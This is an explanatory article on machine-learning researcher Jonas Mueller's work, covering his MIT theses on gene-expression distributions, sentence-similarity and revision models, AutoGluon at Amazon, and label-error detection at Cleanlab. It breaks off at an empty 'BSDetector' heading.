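# Jonas Mueller: research career at MIT, Amazon, Cleanlab and Handshake

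## Who is Jonas Mueller, and what did he research at MIT?

Jonas Mueller is a machine-learning researcher who directs AI research at Handshake, a company that began as a job network for students. He lists three theses: an honors thesis on fruit-fly genetics at the University of California, Berkeley (2013), a master's thesis at MIT (2015) and a doctoral thesis at MIT (2018). According to The Org's career profile *Jonas Mueller*, he interned at Microsoft Research in 2017 and worked at Amazon Web Services from 2018 to 2022, where he co-developed AutoGluon, a package that builds prediction models with little human input. He then became chief scientist of Cleanlab, a data-quality company. In Cerebral Valley's *CV Deep Dive*, he recalls founding it with Curtis Northcutt and Anish Athalye, friends from graduate school at MIT. Handshake bought Cleanlab in January 2026, and Mueller now leads Handshake's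 research on data and evaluations for the most capable AI models.

In machine learning, a model is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, and training means setting those numbers from examples instead of by hand. The examples are the training data, and each one usually has a label, the answer the model should give. SICK, a collection that Mueller used in 2016, has 9,927 pairs of English sentences. Ten people rated how closely the two sentences in each pair were related, from 1 to 5, and the label is the average of their ratings. Researchers train on 5,000 of the pairs and keep the other 4,927 as a test set, because a model could score well on pairs it had trained on just by memorizing their labels. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks like this with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models.

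### The doctoral thesis

Mueller's thesis, *Flexible models for understanding and optimizing complex populations* (2018), distinguishes two reasons for analyzing data about a population. A scientist who wants to understand the population needs results they can interpret, while a black-box model is enough for improving it if the model's recommendations are good. Tommi Jaakkola, a machine-learning researcher, and David Gifford, who works on computational biology, supervised the thesis and also wrote papers with Mueller. Mueller is the first author of all the MIT papers described here, a position that in machine learning usually goes to the person who did most of the work.

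The main application is gene expression, meaning how actively a cell is using each of its genes. Older laboratory methods gave one average for a whole tissue sample. Single-cell sequencing gives a separate reading for each cell, which can reveal differences that an average hides. If a gene's readings are 1 and 5 in two cells from one tissue, and 3 and 3 in two cells from another, the averages are equal. But when the cells are paired in sorted order (1 with 3, 5 with 3), each pair shows a gap of 2. The Wasserstein distance is calculated from these gaps. It measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, so it grows with the share of cells that differ and with how far apart they are. Both of the thesis's methods for understanding populations rely on it.

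In *Principal Differences Analysis*, Mueller and Jaakkola (2015) used the Wasserstein distance to compare two populations across thousands of genes at once. The method takes two tables, one for each population, with a row for each cell and a column for each gene, and returns one weight per gene. Multiplying a cell's readings by the weights and adding them up gives a single number for that cell. The method looks for the weights that push the two populations' numbers as far apart as possible. In symbols, it maximizes D(βᵀX, βᵀY) over weight vectors β of length at most 1, where X and Y are the two populations and D is the squared Wasserstein distance. A single number per cell can reveal a difference between the populations because, by a theorem of Cramér and Wold, two distributions that differ at all must differ along at least one direction β. A sparse version pushes most weights to zero, which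 gives the biologist a short list of genes.

Mueller and Jaakkola ran the sparse version on 10,305 genes in brain cells from young mice, 1,691 from the somatosensory cortex and 1,314 from the hippocampus. The gene *Snca*, which researchers have linked to Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, ranked 11th. LIMMA, a standard tool that tests each gene for a difference in averages, ranked it 349th. *Snca* had changed mainly in that a large group of cells had moved from low to high expression while the rest stayed the same, and a test that looks for shifts in the average is poor at detecting this kind of change.

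Finding genes that biologists already care about is a plausibility check more than a measurement of accuracy. An artificial dataset gives a cleaner test, since there the right answer is known: 20 of its 500 features matter and the other 480 are useless. With its settings chosen automatically, the method kept 46 features, 17 of them relevant. So it found most of what was there, at the price of 29 false leads. (Many manual settings returned 14 relevant features and no false ones.)

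The second method deals with change over time. Mueller's 2015 master's thesis, *Modeling temporally-regulated effects on distributions*, presented an early form of it, and *Modeling Persistent Trends in Distributions* (Mueller, Jaakkola and Gifford, 2015) developed it into a model named TRENDS. The setting is a laboratory that samples cells from a developing tissue at a handful of times and wants to know which genes matter to the development. Cells that are sequenced together share technical distortions, known as batch effects, so the measurements for every cell from one day may be a little low. A general test for differences between days will detect those distortions along with the biological differences.

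TRENDS gets around this by assuming that real development changes gene expression consistently over time, which there is no reason to expect of batch effects. In a trend, each percentile of expression across the cells may rise or fall over time but never reverses direction. The lower percentiles may fall while the upper ones rise, with at most one point in the ranking where the direction switches.

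The model takes the readings for one gene, grouped by batch and time, and finds the sequence of distributions that follows a trend and lies closest to the data in squared Wasserstein distance. When a value at a given percentile breaks the order, the fitting step averages it with its neighbor, so the series 1, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4. The model outputs the fitted sequence, a significance test, and an effect size, Δ, which is the distance between the first and last fitted distributions divided by the number of time points. Ranking genes by Δ gives candidates for further experiments.

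Mueller and colleagues tested how well the assumption works by comparing TRENDS with two general measures of difference on 400 simulated datasets with heavy batch noise. The general measures marked all 400 as significant, including the 200 in which nothing was changing. TRENDS marked only 4 of those 200, but it also missed about two thirds of the real trends. On cells turning into muscle, sampled at four times, it marked only 20 genes as significant, but 9 of the 10 with the largest effects were already known to regulate muscle formation. On the mouse cortex cells it marked 212, and earlier research had tied 7 of the top 10 to brain development. As Mueller and colleagues point out, nobody has a complete list of the genes involved in either process, so the real data cannot show how many of the remaining candidates are wrong.

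The third part of the thesis, according to its abstract, uses Gaussian processes to choose conservative interventions. This matches the method that Mueller, Reshef and colleagues developed with Jaakkola in *Learning Optimal Interventions* (2016). A Gaussian process is a model that returns a prediction with a margin of uncertainty, which widens where data are thin. The method takes a table of measurements, such as the expression of several regulating genes, along with an outcome for each sample and a statement of which changes are feasible. The samples need not have received any treatment. The method then recommends a change for one individual or a whole population, or recommends doing nothing.

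The gain from a change is f(T(x)) − f(x), where f(x) is the expected outcome at measurements x and T(x) is the measurements after the change. Because the gain is uncertain, Mueller and colleagues rank each change by a pessimistic estimate of it, typically the 5th percentile. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, this is the predicted gain minus about 1.64 standard deviations. A change with a predicted gain of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores about 0.36, while one with a predicted gain of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 scores about −0.29, despite its higher predicted gain. Making no change always scores 0, so the method would choose the first change, or no change if only the second were available.

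They tested the method on yeast data for 10 transcription factors (proteins that turn other genes up or down), asking which single gene to knock out to lower the activity of each of 16 target genes. They then checked the proposals against results from laboratory knockouts. Every knockout the cautious method proposed was the best available or close to it, and none was harmful, while ordinary linear regression proposed some harmful ones. Caution made a smaller difference on a second task, changing news articles so that more people share them. The recommended changes lowered predicted popularity for 2 of 300 articles, compared with 4 when the method ignored uncertainty.

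All of this depends on the strong assumptions that no unmeasured cause influences both the measurements and the outcome, and that an intervention changes only its target. The second assumption is doubtful in the yeast example because genes regulate one another. Mueller and his coauthors prove that, under certain causal structures, such side effects do not change which intervention is best. The dataset is also fixed, so it gains no new data when someone follows the recommendations. *Low-rank Bandit Methods for High-dimensional Dynamic Pricing*, by Mueller, Syrgkanis and Taddy, instead considers a seller who sets prices for many products, observes demand and adjusts the prices. Their algorithm's revenue approaches that of the best fixed prices at a rate that depends on the number of underlying factors that drive demand, not the number of products.

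### Turning sentences into vectors

The thesis abstract does not mention two papers on text from the same years. In the first, *Siamese Recurrent Architectures for Learning Sentence Similarity* (2016), Mueller and Aditya Thyagarajan, then at the M. S. Ramaiah Institute of Technology in India, tried to score how close two sentences are in meaning. Counting shared words fails because two sentences can mean the same thing with no words in common, or contain the same words in an order that changes the meaning.

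Their model contains a recurrent neural network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a running vector, a list of numbers, at every word. They chose a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which has extra components that control what it stores and drops, so that information from early words can last to the end of a long sentence. Each word enters as a ready-made vector of 300 numbers. The running vector has 50, and its final value represents the whole sentence. The model is called "siamese" because two copies of the network, with identical weights, process the two sentences and produce vectors h1 and h2. Because the weights are identical, a given sentence always gets the same vector, whichever copy processes it.

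The similarity is then exp(−||h1 − h2||₁), where ||h1 − h2||₁ is the Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences at each position, ignoring minus signs. For example, with two numbers per vector instead of 50, suppose h1 is (0.2, 0.5) and h2 is (0.1, 0.9). The differences are 0.1 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.5 and the similarity is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and near 0 for vectors far apart. During training, the authors compare it with the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and adjust the shared weights to reduce the squared error.

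Rival systems fed their sentence vectors into a trained classifier, which could make up for weaknesses in the vectors. Mueller and Thyagarajan left out this classifier so that the vectors themselves had to represent the sentences' meaning. This also made the vectors easier to inspect. One of the 50 numbers in each vector separated sentences containing words like "no" and "not" from the rest, though the network had not been explicitly trained to detect negation.

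They tested the model on SICK against the best entries from a 2014 competition and three newer neural networks. Skip-thoughts learns sentence vectors by predicting neighboring sentences, Tree-LSTM follows a sentence's grammatical structure, and an elaborate convolutional network compares sentences at several scales. The main score is Pearson correlation with the human labels, where 1 is perfect.

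| System | Pearson correlation | Spearman (rank) correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECNU (2014 competition) | 0.8414 | – | – |
| Skip-thoughts | 0.8655 | 0.7995 | 0.2561 |
| Tree-LSTM | 0.8676 | 0.8083 | 0.2532 |
| Convolutional network | 0.8686 | 0.8047 | 0.2606 |
| Mueller and Thyagarajan | 0.8822 | 0.8345 | 0.2286 |

For example, one sentence pair describes a person performing tricks on a motorcycle and a performer "tricking a person on a motorcycle". The human label is 2.6. The new model gave 2.9, while skip-thoughts gave 4.4, apparently because of the shared words.

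The lead over the convolutional network is about 0.014 and may not come from the LSTM's design. Mueller and Thyagarajan had added 10,022 training examples, made by replacing words with synonyms, and without these the correlation dropped by 0.04. That would put the model behind all three neural rivals. Pretraining on an earlier set of sentence pairs added another 0.02. Mueller and Thyagarajan acknowledge that the table compares complete systems and is not a fair comparison of learning algorithms. The result does support the claim that a plain LSTM with a one-line similarity formula could keep up with much more complicated designs if it had enough examples.

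### Revising a sentence

If nearby vectors stand for similar sentences, one could also move a vector slightly and turn it back into text. Mueller, Gifford and Jaakkola (2017) built a method on this idea in *Sequence to Better Sequence*. The training data are sentences, each with a number attached, such as a score for how positive it sounds. They include no before-and-after examples of revisions.

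The method trains three networks together. An encoder turns a sentence into a vector, or code, a predictor estimates the outcome from the code, and a decoder turns a code back into a sentence. To revise a sentence, the method first encodes it and predicts its outcome. It then repeatedly changes the code by a small step in the direction that raises the prediction fastest, keeping the code within a region around its starting point. Finally, the decoder produces the most likely sentence for the final code.

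The limit is needed because the predictor and decoder learned from codes of real sentences. Far from those codes their output is unreliable, yet the predicted outcome may keep rising. On beer reviews, a long unrestricted climb often ended in the word "excellent" seven times in a row, which gets a nearly perfect score for positivity. To set the limit, the encoder produces a bell-shaped distribution of plausible codes for each sentence, as well as a single best one, and the revised code must have a density of at least α under that distribution. The user picks α, and a larger value keeps the revision closer to the original. Part of a code might also raise the predicted outcome without affecting the decoded sentence, so training penalizes the model when decoding a code and encoding the result changes the prediction.

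They prove two kinds of guarantee, both holding with high probability. The first is that p(x*) ≥ (αγ/η) · p(x₀), where p(x) is the probability of a sentence x in ordinary text, x₀ is the original and x* is the revision. γ reflects how well the encoder's spread matches the true one, and η is a cap on how sharply the true spread can peak at the revised code. A natural sentence should therefore not turn into gibberish, but the bound is very loose in practice. Most of the experiments set the logarithm of α to −10,000, which makes the right-hand side practically zero, and the authors call their bounds "overly stringent" compared with what they measured. The second guarantee is that the predicted improvement differs from the true expected improvement by at most twice the prediction error plus the error from decoding and re-encoding. This is reassuring if the networks are accurate, but the guarantee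 does not establish how accurate they are.

The first experiment used artificial strings of 10 to 20 letters, with the number of A's as the outcome. The method raised the outcome by an average of 0.51 standard deviations. Trying 100 random edits and keeping the best one raised it by 0.45, while a simpler encoder and decoder with no limit on the climb raised it by 0.05. With 100 training strings instead of 10,000, the method's gain fell to 0.02.

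The difference between the methods was clearer on real sentences. On 1,000 sentences from beer reviews, the gain in positivity was 0.52 standard deviations, against 0.19 for random edits, even though the random edits got 1,000 tries per sentence. "This smells pretty bad" became "smells pretty delightful!", a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Other revisions were worse, such as "i definitely enjoy how old is the bottle is," from a reviewer who was unsure of a bottle's age. In a last experiment, the authors trained the model to tell Shakespeare from later writers and used it to make modern sentences more Shakespearean. "Where are you, henry??" became "where art thou, keeper??", but "you are both the same size" became "you are both wretched men". They give examples but no score for this experiment, and they concede that the method still has difficulty keeping the meaning of a text,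 which is a serious gap in a tool meant to improve someone's writing.

The methods in both papers are now dated. Within a few years, transformers, networks that relate all the words of a text to one another directly, replaced LSTMs and other recurrent networks in most language work, and someone who wants a sentence rewritten today would ask a large language model. Researchers still work on changing sequences to improve a score. *Learning Extrapolative Sequence Transformations from Markov Chains* (2025) does this for proteins and text. It trains a model on the intermediate results of a random search, and the model then generates sequences piece by piece.

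## What did Mueller build at Amazon?

Mueller's best-known work at Amazon is AutoGluon-Tabular, the part of the AutoGluon package that makes predictions from tables. The Org lists him as a Senior Applied Scientist at Amazon Web Services (AWS) from 2018 to 2022. VentureBeat called him an "applied scientist" in January 2020, so the senior title may have come later. It is less clear when he left. Northcutt dates Cleanlab's first logo to 2021 in his company history, *Cleanlab*, but MIT News still described Mueller as a scientist at Amazon that December in *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*. Either the two jobs overlapped for some months, or MIT News took his affiliation from a paper he had finished earlier. Mueller also published the label-error study with Northcutt and Athalye in 2021.

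### How AutoGluon works

AWS released AutoGluon's code at its re:Invent conference in 2019, according to AWS's *Machine learning with AutoGluon, an open source AutoML library*. CIO gives the official launch date as January 9, 2020. AutoGluon is an automated machine learning (AutoML) package. A typical task starts with a table of past customers, one per row, with columns for age, city and whether the customer left. The aim is to predict the last column, called the label, for new customers.

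Earlier AutoML systems mostly tried many combinations of model type and settings fixed before training, such as how deep a decision tree may grow, and looked for the best. Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020) argued in *AutoGluon-Tabular* that this wastes time on combinations that no reasonable data scientist would consider. AutoGluon instead trains a short list of models with preset settings and uses the remaining time to combine them. Competitors on Kaggle, a site for prediction contests, had long combined models by hand. The winners of one contest fed the outputs of 33 models into three more and averaged the results.

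The user supplies the table and names the label column. AutoGluon predicts a category if the labels are text, and a number if they are numeric and rarely repeat. It then sorts the other columns into numbers, categories, text and dates. It treats a column as text if the entries are mostly unique strings with several spaces, and converts the text into counts of short word sequences. It drops columns such as user IDs, whose values never repeat and probably predict nothing. It puts missing categorical values in a separate "Unknown" category, because the absence of a value can be informative.

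The system then trains six kinds of model on the processed table. Four of them combine many decision trees, which split the rows by one column at a time (age over 40, then city). The fifth, k-nearest neighbors, predicts from the most similar rows in the training data, and the sixth is a neural network. The network is useful partly because its decision boundaries tend to differ from those of the trees, and combining models helps most when they make different errors. The system trains dependable models first, so that it still has a trained model to return when time is short.

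The next step is stacking, in which further models train on the predictions of the first ones. A second-layer model might learn that the neural network is more reliable for young customers and the trees for older ones. But a model usually predicts its own training rows much better than new rows, so its predictions on those training rows can mislead the second layer.

Suppose each row of the table is a customer, and one first-layer model copies the label of the most similar training row. For a training row, that is the row itself, so the model is always right. On new customers it is right 60% of the time, while a random forest, one of the tree models, is right 80% of the time. A second-layer model trained on the first-layer predictions for the training rows would learn to repeat the copying model's answers, so it too would be right 60% of the time on new customers.

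With five folds, AutoGluon splits the 1,000 rows into five chunks of 200. It trains five copies of each model, each on 800 rows, and uses each copy to predict the 200 rows left out of its training. This produces one "out-of-fold" prediction for every row. The copying model's out-of-fold predictions are right only about 60% of the time, as they would be on new customers, so the second layer can learn to rely mainly on the forest. For a new customer, AutoGluon averages the five copies' predictions. Setting aside 200 rows for the second layer would be simpler, but would leave that layer only those 200 to train on.

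The second layer uses the same six kinds of model, again trained in folds, and each receives the original columns as well as the first layer's predictions. Finally, AutoGluon builds a weighted average by repeatedly adding whichever model most improves accuracy on the out-of-fold predictions. A model added three times out of ten gets a weight of 0.3.

A little information still leaks because some models use the left-out chunk to decide when to stop training. This makes their out-of-fold predictions slightly too good, and each further layer can magnify the error. When there is time, AutoGluon therefore repeats the procedure with different random chunks and averages the results.

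### The 2020 comparison

Erickson, Mueller and their coauthors compared AutoGluon with five other systems on 50 tasks. Of these, 39 were classification datasets from the OpenML AutoML Benchmark, a public collection, and 11 were Kaggle competitions. Each system had one or four hours per task on the OpenML datasets and four or eight on the Kaggle ones. With four hours, the results were:

| System | OpenML: tasks where it was best (of 39) | OpenML: tasks where it failed | Kaggle: tasks where it was best (of 11) | Kaggle: average share of teams beaten |
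|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon | 23 | 1 | 7 | 70% |
| Google AutoML Tables | 4 | 14 | 3 | 63% |
| H2O AutoML | 2 | 8 | 0 | 51% |
| auto-sklearn | 3 | 6 | 1 | 48% |
| TPOT | 5 | 5 | 0 | 47% |
| Auto-WEKA | 1 | 6 | 0 | 21% |

The last column covers the seven competitions in which every system finished. The paper's abstract highlights two competitions in which AutoGluon beat 99% of the participants after four hours. It would have placed 42nd of 3,505 teams in a contest to classify products for the Otto Group, and 39th of 2,920 in one on insurance claims for BNP Paribas Cardif. The exact figures are 98.8% and 98.7%, which round to 99%. The 70% average is a better guide to what a user could expect.

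AutoGluon's own developers ran this comparison, but they published their code and asked the developers of the open-source rivals to confirm the settings. Kaggle's servers scored the competition entries against labels that AutoGluon's developers could not see. The rivals were also about as accurate as they had been in the original OpenML benchmark, which other researchers ran.

The failure counts are weaker evidence. In a fuller test with ten splits of each dataset, H2O failed on 9 datasets and auto-sklearn on 7, compared with 2 and 1 in the original benchmark. Mueller and his coauthors, who did not retry failed runs, think the counts differ because the original organizers did. When they added the original scores to the ranking, AutoGluon still came first on 24 of the 39 datasets. They left out competitions that involved forecasting over time and nearly all of those that required joining several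 files, so the results apply mainly to single, tidy tables.

Mueller and his coauthors removed parts of the system one after another to find out which mattered. The average rank among the five versions worsened from 1.9 for the full system to 2.1 without repeated folds, 2.9 without the second layer as well, 3.9 without folds at all, and 4.2 without the neural network. Because the removals were cumulative, the last figure does not show how much the network adds to the full system. The second layer does seem to save a lot of training time, since without it, four hours of training gave about the same average rank as one hour with the full system.

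### Where AutoGluon stands now

AutoGluon's main competition now comes from tabular foundation models. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model trains once on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table, it reads the labeled rows as context and predicts the labels of the other rows in one pass, without further training.

Researchers usually compare these systems on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that uses Elo ratings. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. In 2025, AutoGluon's maintainers reported that a new "extreme" setting in version 1.4 scored 290 points higher than version 1.3. In early 2026, AutoGluon still led every individual foundation model on TabArena, according to *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* in the newsletter mindfulmodeler (2026). But in May, Grinsztajn, Flöge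 and colleagues (2026) reported in *TabPFN-3* that their foundation model's "Thinking" mode outperformed AutoGluon 1.5 extreme and was ten times faster.

AutoGluon 1.6 followed later in 2026. The company Prior Labs, which makes the TabPFN models, included it in the comparison in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), published that September:

| Method | Elo on TabArena | Training time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
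| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.8 seconds |
| AutoGluon 1.6, noncommercial | 1786 | 14.5 seconds |
| AutoGluon 1.6, extreme | 1737 | 11.6 seconds |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 1.3 seconds |
| RealMLP, a neural network, tuned and ensembled | 1474 | 2,951 seconds |
| LightGBM, boosted trees, tuned and ensembled | 1404 | 417 seconds |

AutoGluon therefore remains far ahead of the kinds of model it used in 2020, but it no longer leads. The top two rows' margins of error overlap. In November, Qu and colleagues reported that the largest Kumo Tabular model ranked first on TabArena even when the ranking included AutoML systems.

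AutoGluon has changed a great deal since Mueller left. The release notes for AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0* state that the extreme setting now relies mainly on three foundation models, Nori, TabICLv2 and TabDPT-Turbo, alongside LightGBM, and that the noncommercial setting adds TabPFN-3. That combination is rated 155 points above TabPFN-3 alone. Some of the gain may come from new ways of preparing the columns, but the result suggests that the 2020 paper's central idea, combining models instead of looking for the best one, still works.

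AI coding agents now build pipelines that compete with AutoGluon and models that it can use. In *TabFM-Auto* (2026), pipelines that agents had developed around foundation models reached an Elo of 1966 on TabArena's classification tasks, compared with 1665 for AutoGluon 1.5 extreme. In one experiment, *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) offered AutoGluon eight agent-written model configurations per dataset. AutoGluon included some of them in its final average on 43 of 45 datasets and gave them 54% of the weight on average.

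Many of the people behind these results have a stake in them. Erickson is the first author of the paper that introduced TabArena and is also on the TabPFN-3.5 development team. According to the mindfulmodeler newsletter, there is no sign of anything improper in Prior Labs' links to TabArena, but it would be better if an independent party ran the evaluation.

### Who deserves the credit?

In Cleanlab's company history, Northcutt writes that Mueller "built Amazon AWS's auto-ML solution" and "led their open-source". This gives Mueller too much of the credit. The 2020 AutoGluon paper has seven authors and lists Erickson and Mueller as equal first authors. Erickson is the lead developer, according to the conference biography *Nick Erickson* (PyData, 2023). Erickson started AutoGluon in 2018 as a personal toolkit for competitions, then joined Amazon in 2019 to release it as open source and work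 on it full time. Coauthor Alexander Shirkov's involvement also dates back to the 2018 toolkit, according to PyData's *Alexander Shirkov*.

Mueller says he "co-developed" AutoGluon, which fits this evidence. He was a principal author of the paper describing the method and one of the people who spoke publicly for the project at its launch, but the sources do not show who wrote which parts of the software. He also continued the research. He and Rasool Fakoor were co-first authors of a 2020 paper about training simple, fast models to imitate slow ensembles, and he and Xingjian Shi were co-first authors of a 2021 benchmark for tables that contain text.

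Alexander Smola is the last author of all three papers. NYU's *AutoGluon* (2023) lists him as a vice president and distinguished scientist at AWS. He coauthored ten papers on Mueller's publication list, several of them on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

### Confident answers from meaningless pixels

Another line of work from these years began at MIT. Mueller, Brandon Carter, Siddhartha Jain and David Gifford, who had co-supervised Mueller's thesis, wanted to find out which parts of an input a model's decision depends on. Their 2018 paper, *What made you do this?*, proposed looking for a "sufficient input subset", a minimal set of features, such as words or pixels, that keeps the model's confidence above a chosen threshold when all other features are missing. Carter and Mueller are equal first authors.

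The method removes features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowers the model's confidence least. It then keeps the features that lasted longest, as many as it takes for the model's confidence to reach the threshold. Suppose a model is 97% confident that "this beer smells delightful" is positive, and the threshold is 90%. If the model is still 93% confident when only "delightful" is left, that word is a sufficient subset. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any kind of model.

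Images have too many pixels for this method. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and testing every remaining pixel before each removal would take about 1.3 billion runs of the model. For *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain, Mueller and Gifford developed a faster version that removes pixels in batches. It chooses each batch using gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's confidence is to each pixel.

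They tried it on models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The models still made confident predictions with 95% of an image masked. That left about 51 of the image's 1,024 pixels, and people could not recognize anything in them. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, pixels near the border were often enough for a confident prediction. MIT News reports confidence of over 90% from images that showed mainly their edges. The authors call this overinterpretation.

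It can happen because training rewards any pattern that separates the categories, whether or not it is part of the object. If photographs of traffic lights tend to have a certain kind of sky along the top, a model can use the sky to identify them. The test photographs come from the same collection and have the same kind of sky, so the model scores well on them and test accuracy does not reveal the problem. The problem might appear only when someone uses the model on photographs from elsewhere.

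A mostly blank image is unlike anything in the training data, so a model's confidence on it may be an accident. To check this, the researchers trained new models on the leftover pixels alone. These models also reached high test accuracy, so the pixels carry real information about the categories in these datasets. This does not prove that the original models ignore the object when the whole image is visible.

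Averaging several models reduced overinterpretation, as did randomly hiding parts of the input during training. Carter told MIT News that the datasets are the underlying problem. One remedy suggested in the article is to train models on photographs of objects against uninformative backgrounds.

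## What did Mueller do as Cleanlab's chief scientist?

Mueller's research at Cleanlab began with finding errors in datasets and moved on to estimating when a language model's answer is wrong. He founded the company in 2021 with Curtis Northcutt, who became chief executive, and Anish Athalye, who became chief technology officer. In an interview with Cerebral Valley, Mueller says the decision to start the company came at the end of that year.

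The company grew out of a problem that Northcutt ran into as a doctoral student at MIT. According to Northcutt, he built the system that MIT and Harvard used to detect cheating in their online courses, but so many of the "cheater" labels were wrong that he could not train a model on them. He started writing software to find the wrong labels and released it in 2017 as an open-source package, cleanlab. Isaac Chuang, a quantum-computing researcher, supervised his doctorate and later advised the company. Northcutt and Chuang treated a wrong label like a bit that flips on a noisy line. One can undo some of the damage by estimating how often each label turns into each other label.

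Cerebral Valley's introduction credits all three founders with starting the open-source project. Mueller gives himself a smaller role in the interview, saying that Northcutt had the problem and discussed it with him and the other co-founder. Mueller is not an author of the paper that sets out the package's central method. He brought from Amazon a view of where AutoML fell short. He says software engineers with no training in machine learning could use it to build good models from tutorial datasets, but got little out of it at work because their companies' data were full of problems they could not diagnose.

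Athalye's field was computer systems, and he finished his doctorate in 2023, according to MIT News. Cleanlab also hired Aditya Thyagarajan, Mueller's coauthor on the 2016 sentence-similarity paper, who is listed on the company's *The Team* page. Cleanlab announced a $25 million funding round in October 2023. It had 29 employees when Mueller gave the interview.

### How confident learning finds a wrong label

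*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) described the method behind the package. The method needs only the labels and a model's predicted probabilities, so it works with any kind of model and data. The predictions must be out-of-fold, like the ones AutoGluon uses for stacking, because a model that has trained on an image may have memorized its wrong label.

Suppose a photograph of a jaguar is labeled "leopard", and the model gives it a probability of 0.55 for jaguar and 0.40 for leopard. Neither label is clearly favored, so the method compares each probability with the model's average for images that have that label. The average probability of leopard across images labeled "leopard" is 0.90, and the average probability of jaguar across images labeled "jaguar" is 0.50. The photograph's probability is below average for leopard and above average for jaguar, so the method counts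 it as a mislabeled jaguar.

If the model gives an image labeled "jaguar" a probability of 0.55 for leopard and 0.45 for jaguar, the method does not count the label as an error, because 0.55 is far below the leopard average of 0.90. A simpler method that flagged every disagreement between model and label would flag this one, along with many other correct labels in categories where the model tends to be overconfident.

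The threshold for a label j is the average predicted probability of j over the examples that carry that label. An example labeled i counts as a true j if its predicted probability of j reaches that threshold. If several labels reach their thresholds, the example counts as the most probable of them. The counts form a table of which labels people confuse and how often. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles had the broader label "projectile". A user can then correct or remove the suspect examples and retrain the model.

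The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on what the object really is. This is partly reasonable, since people are more likely to mistake a leopard for a jaguar than for a bathtub. But it also implies that a blurred photograph of a leopard is no more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one.

### Errors in famous test sets

Mueller's best-known work on label errors dates from before he joined the company. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for errors in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. The paper gives Mueller's affiliation as AWS. Researchers already knew that training labels could be wrong, but wrong labels in a test set cause a different problem, because a model's correct prediction is scored as a mistake.

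Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used confident learning to estimate how many errors each dataset had and pick out the examples most likely to be mislabeled. They showed each of these candidates to five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers saw the existing label and the model's preferred alternative, and said whether the example showed the first, the second, both or neither. An example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose the existing label. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a random sample of the candidates.

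| Dataset | Candidates | Checked by people | Confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
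| QuickDraw (sketches) | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

The average over all ten datasets was 3.3%. About half of the candidates turned out to be errors, so the human check was essential.

"Error" is a broad term here. A majority of workers agreed on the alternative label for only 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors. They saw both objects in 597 cases and neither in 293, and reached no majority in the other 598. The method also misses some errors. Experts who examined a sample of unflagged ImageNet pictures found problems with 16% of the labels, which suggests a total error rate near 20%. Both labels applied in more than half of those cases, and the experts would have replaced the given label with the alternative in only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures.

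Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 existing models on ImageNet and found that correcting the labels left their ranking largely unchanged, so the title's claim that these errors "destabilize" benchmarks needs qualification. The ranking reversed only when they ranked the models on the mislabeled pictures alone. NASNet, a large network, ranked 1st on the original labels of those pictures and 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The large models had apparently learned to reproduce the labelers' habitual mistakes.

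This reversal is partly arithmetic, since a model that repeats a wrong label cannot also give the right one. The choice of pictures may matter too. The candidates came from the predictions of another network, ResNet-50, so the subset consists of pictures for which people chose ResNet-50's answer over the label. That probably favors ResNet-50, which came second, and its smaller version, ResNet-18.

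Still, the effect could change which model is best on a messier dataset. Suppose a large model is right on 80% of the correctly labeled pictures and 20% of the mislabeled ones, while a small model is right on 78% and 50%. If 3% of the pictures are mislabeled, the large model is right more often overall (78.2% against 77.2%). If 10% are mislabeled, the small model is ahead (75.2% against 74.0%). But anyone who scored the two models on the uncorrected labels would probably still choose the large one. To find where this happens on real data, the researchers removed correctly labeled pictures at random, which raised the share of mislabeled ones. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 once that share had grown from 2.9% to about 9%. Many company datasets may well have that many label errors, but by this count ImageNet does not.

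At Cleanlab, Mueller continued this work with the company's engineers. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) combines labels from several people with a model's prediction to estimate the correct label, how certain it is, and how reliable each person is. Mueller's publication list also includes 2022 papers on mislabeled words in text and on examples unlike anything in the training data. In December 2025, he and Hui Wen Goh returned to faulty benchmarks with a study of errors in structured-output tests, in which a language model must return information in fixed fields, such as the date and total of an invoice.

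### BSDetector

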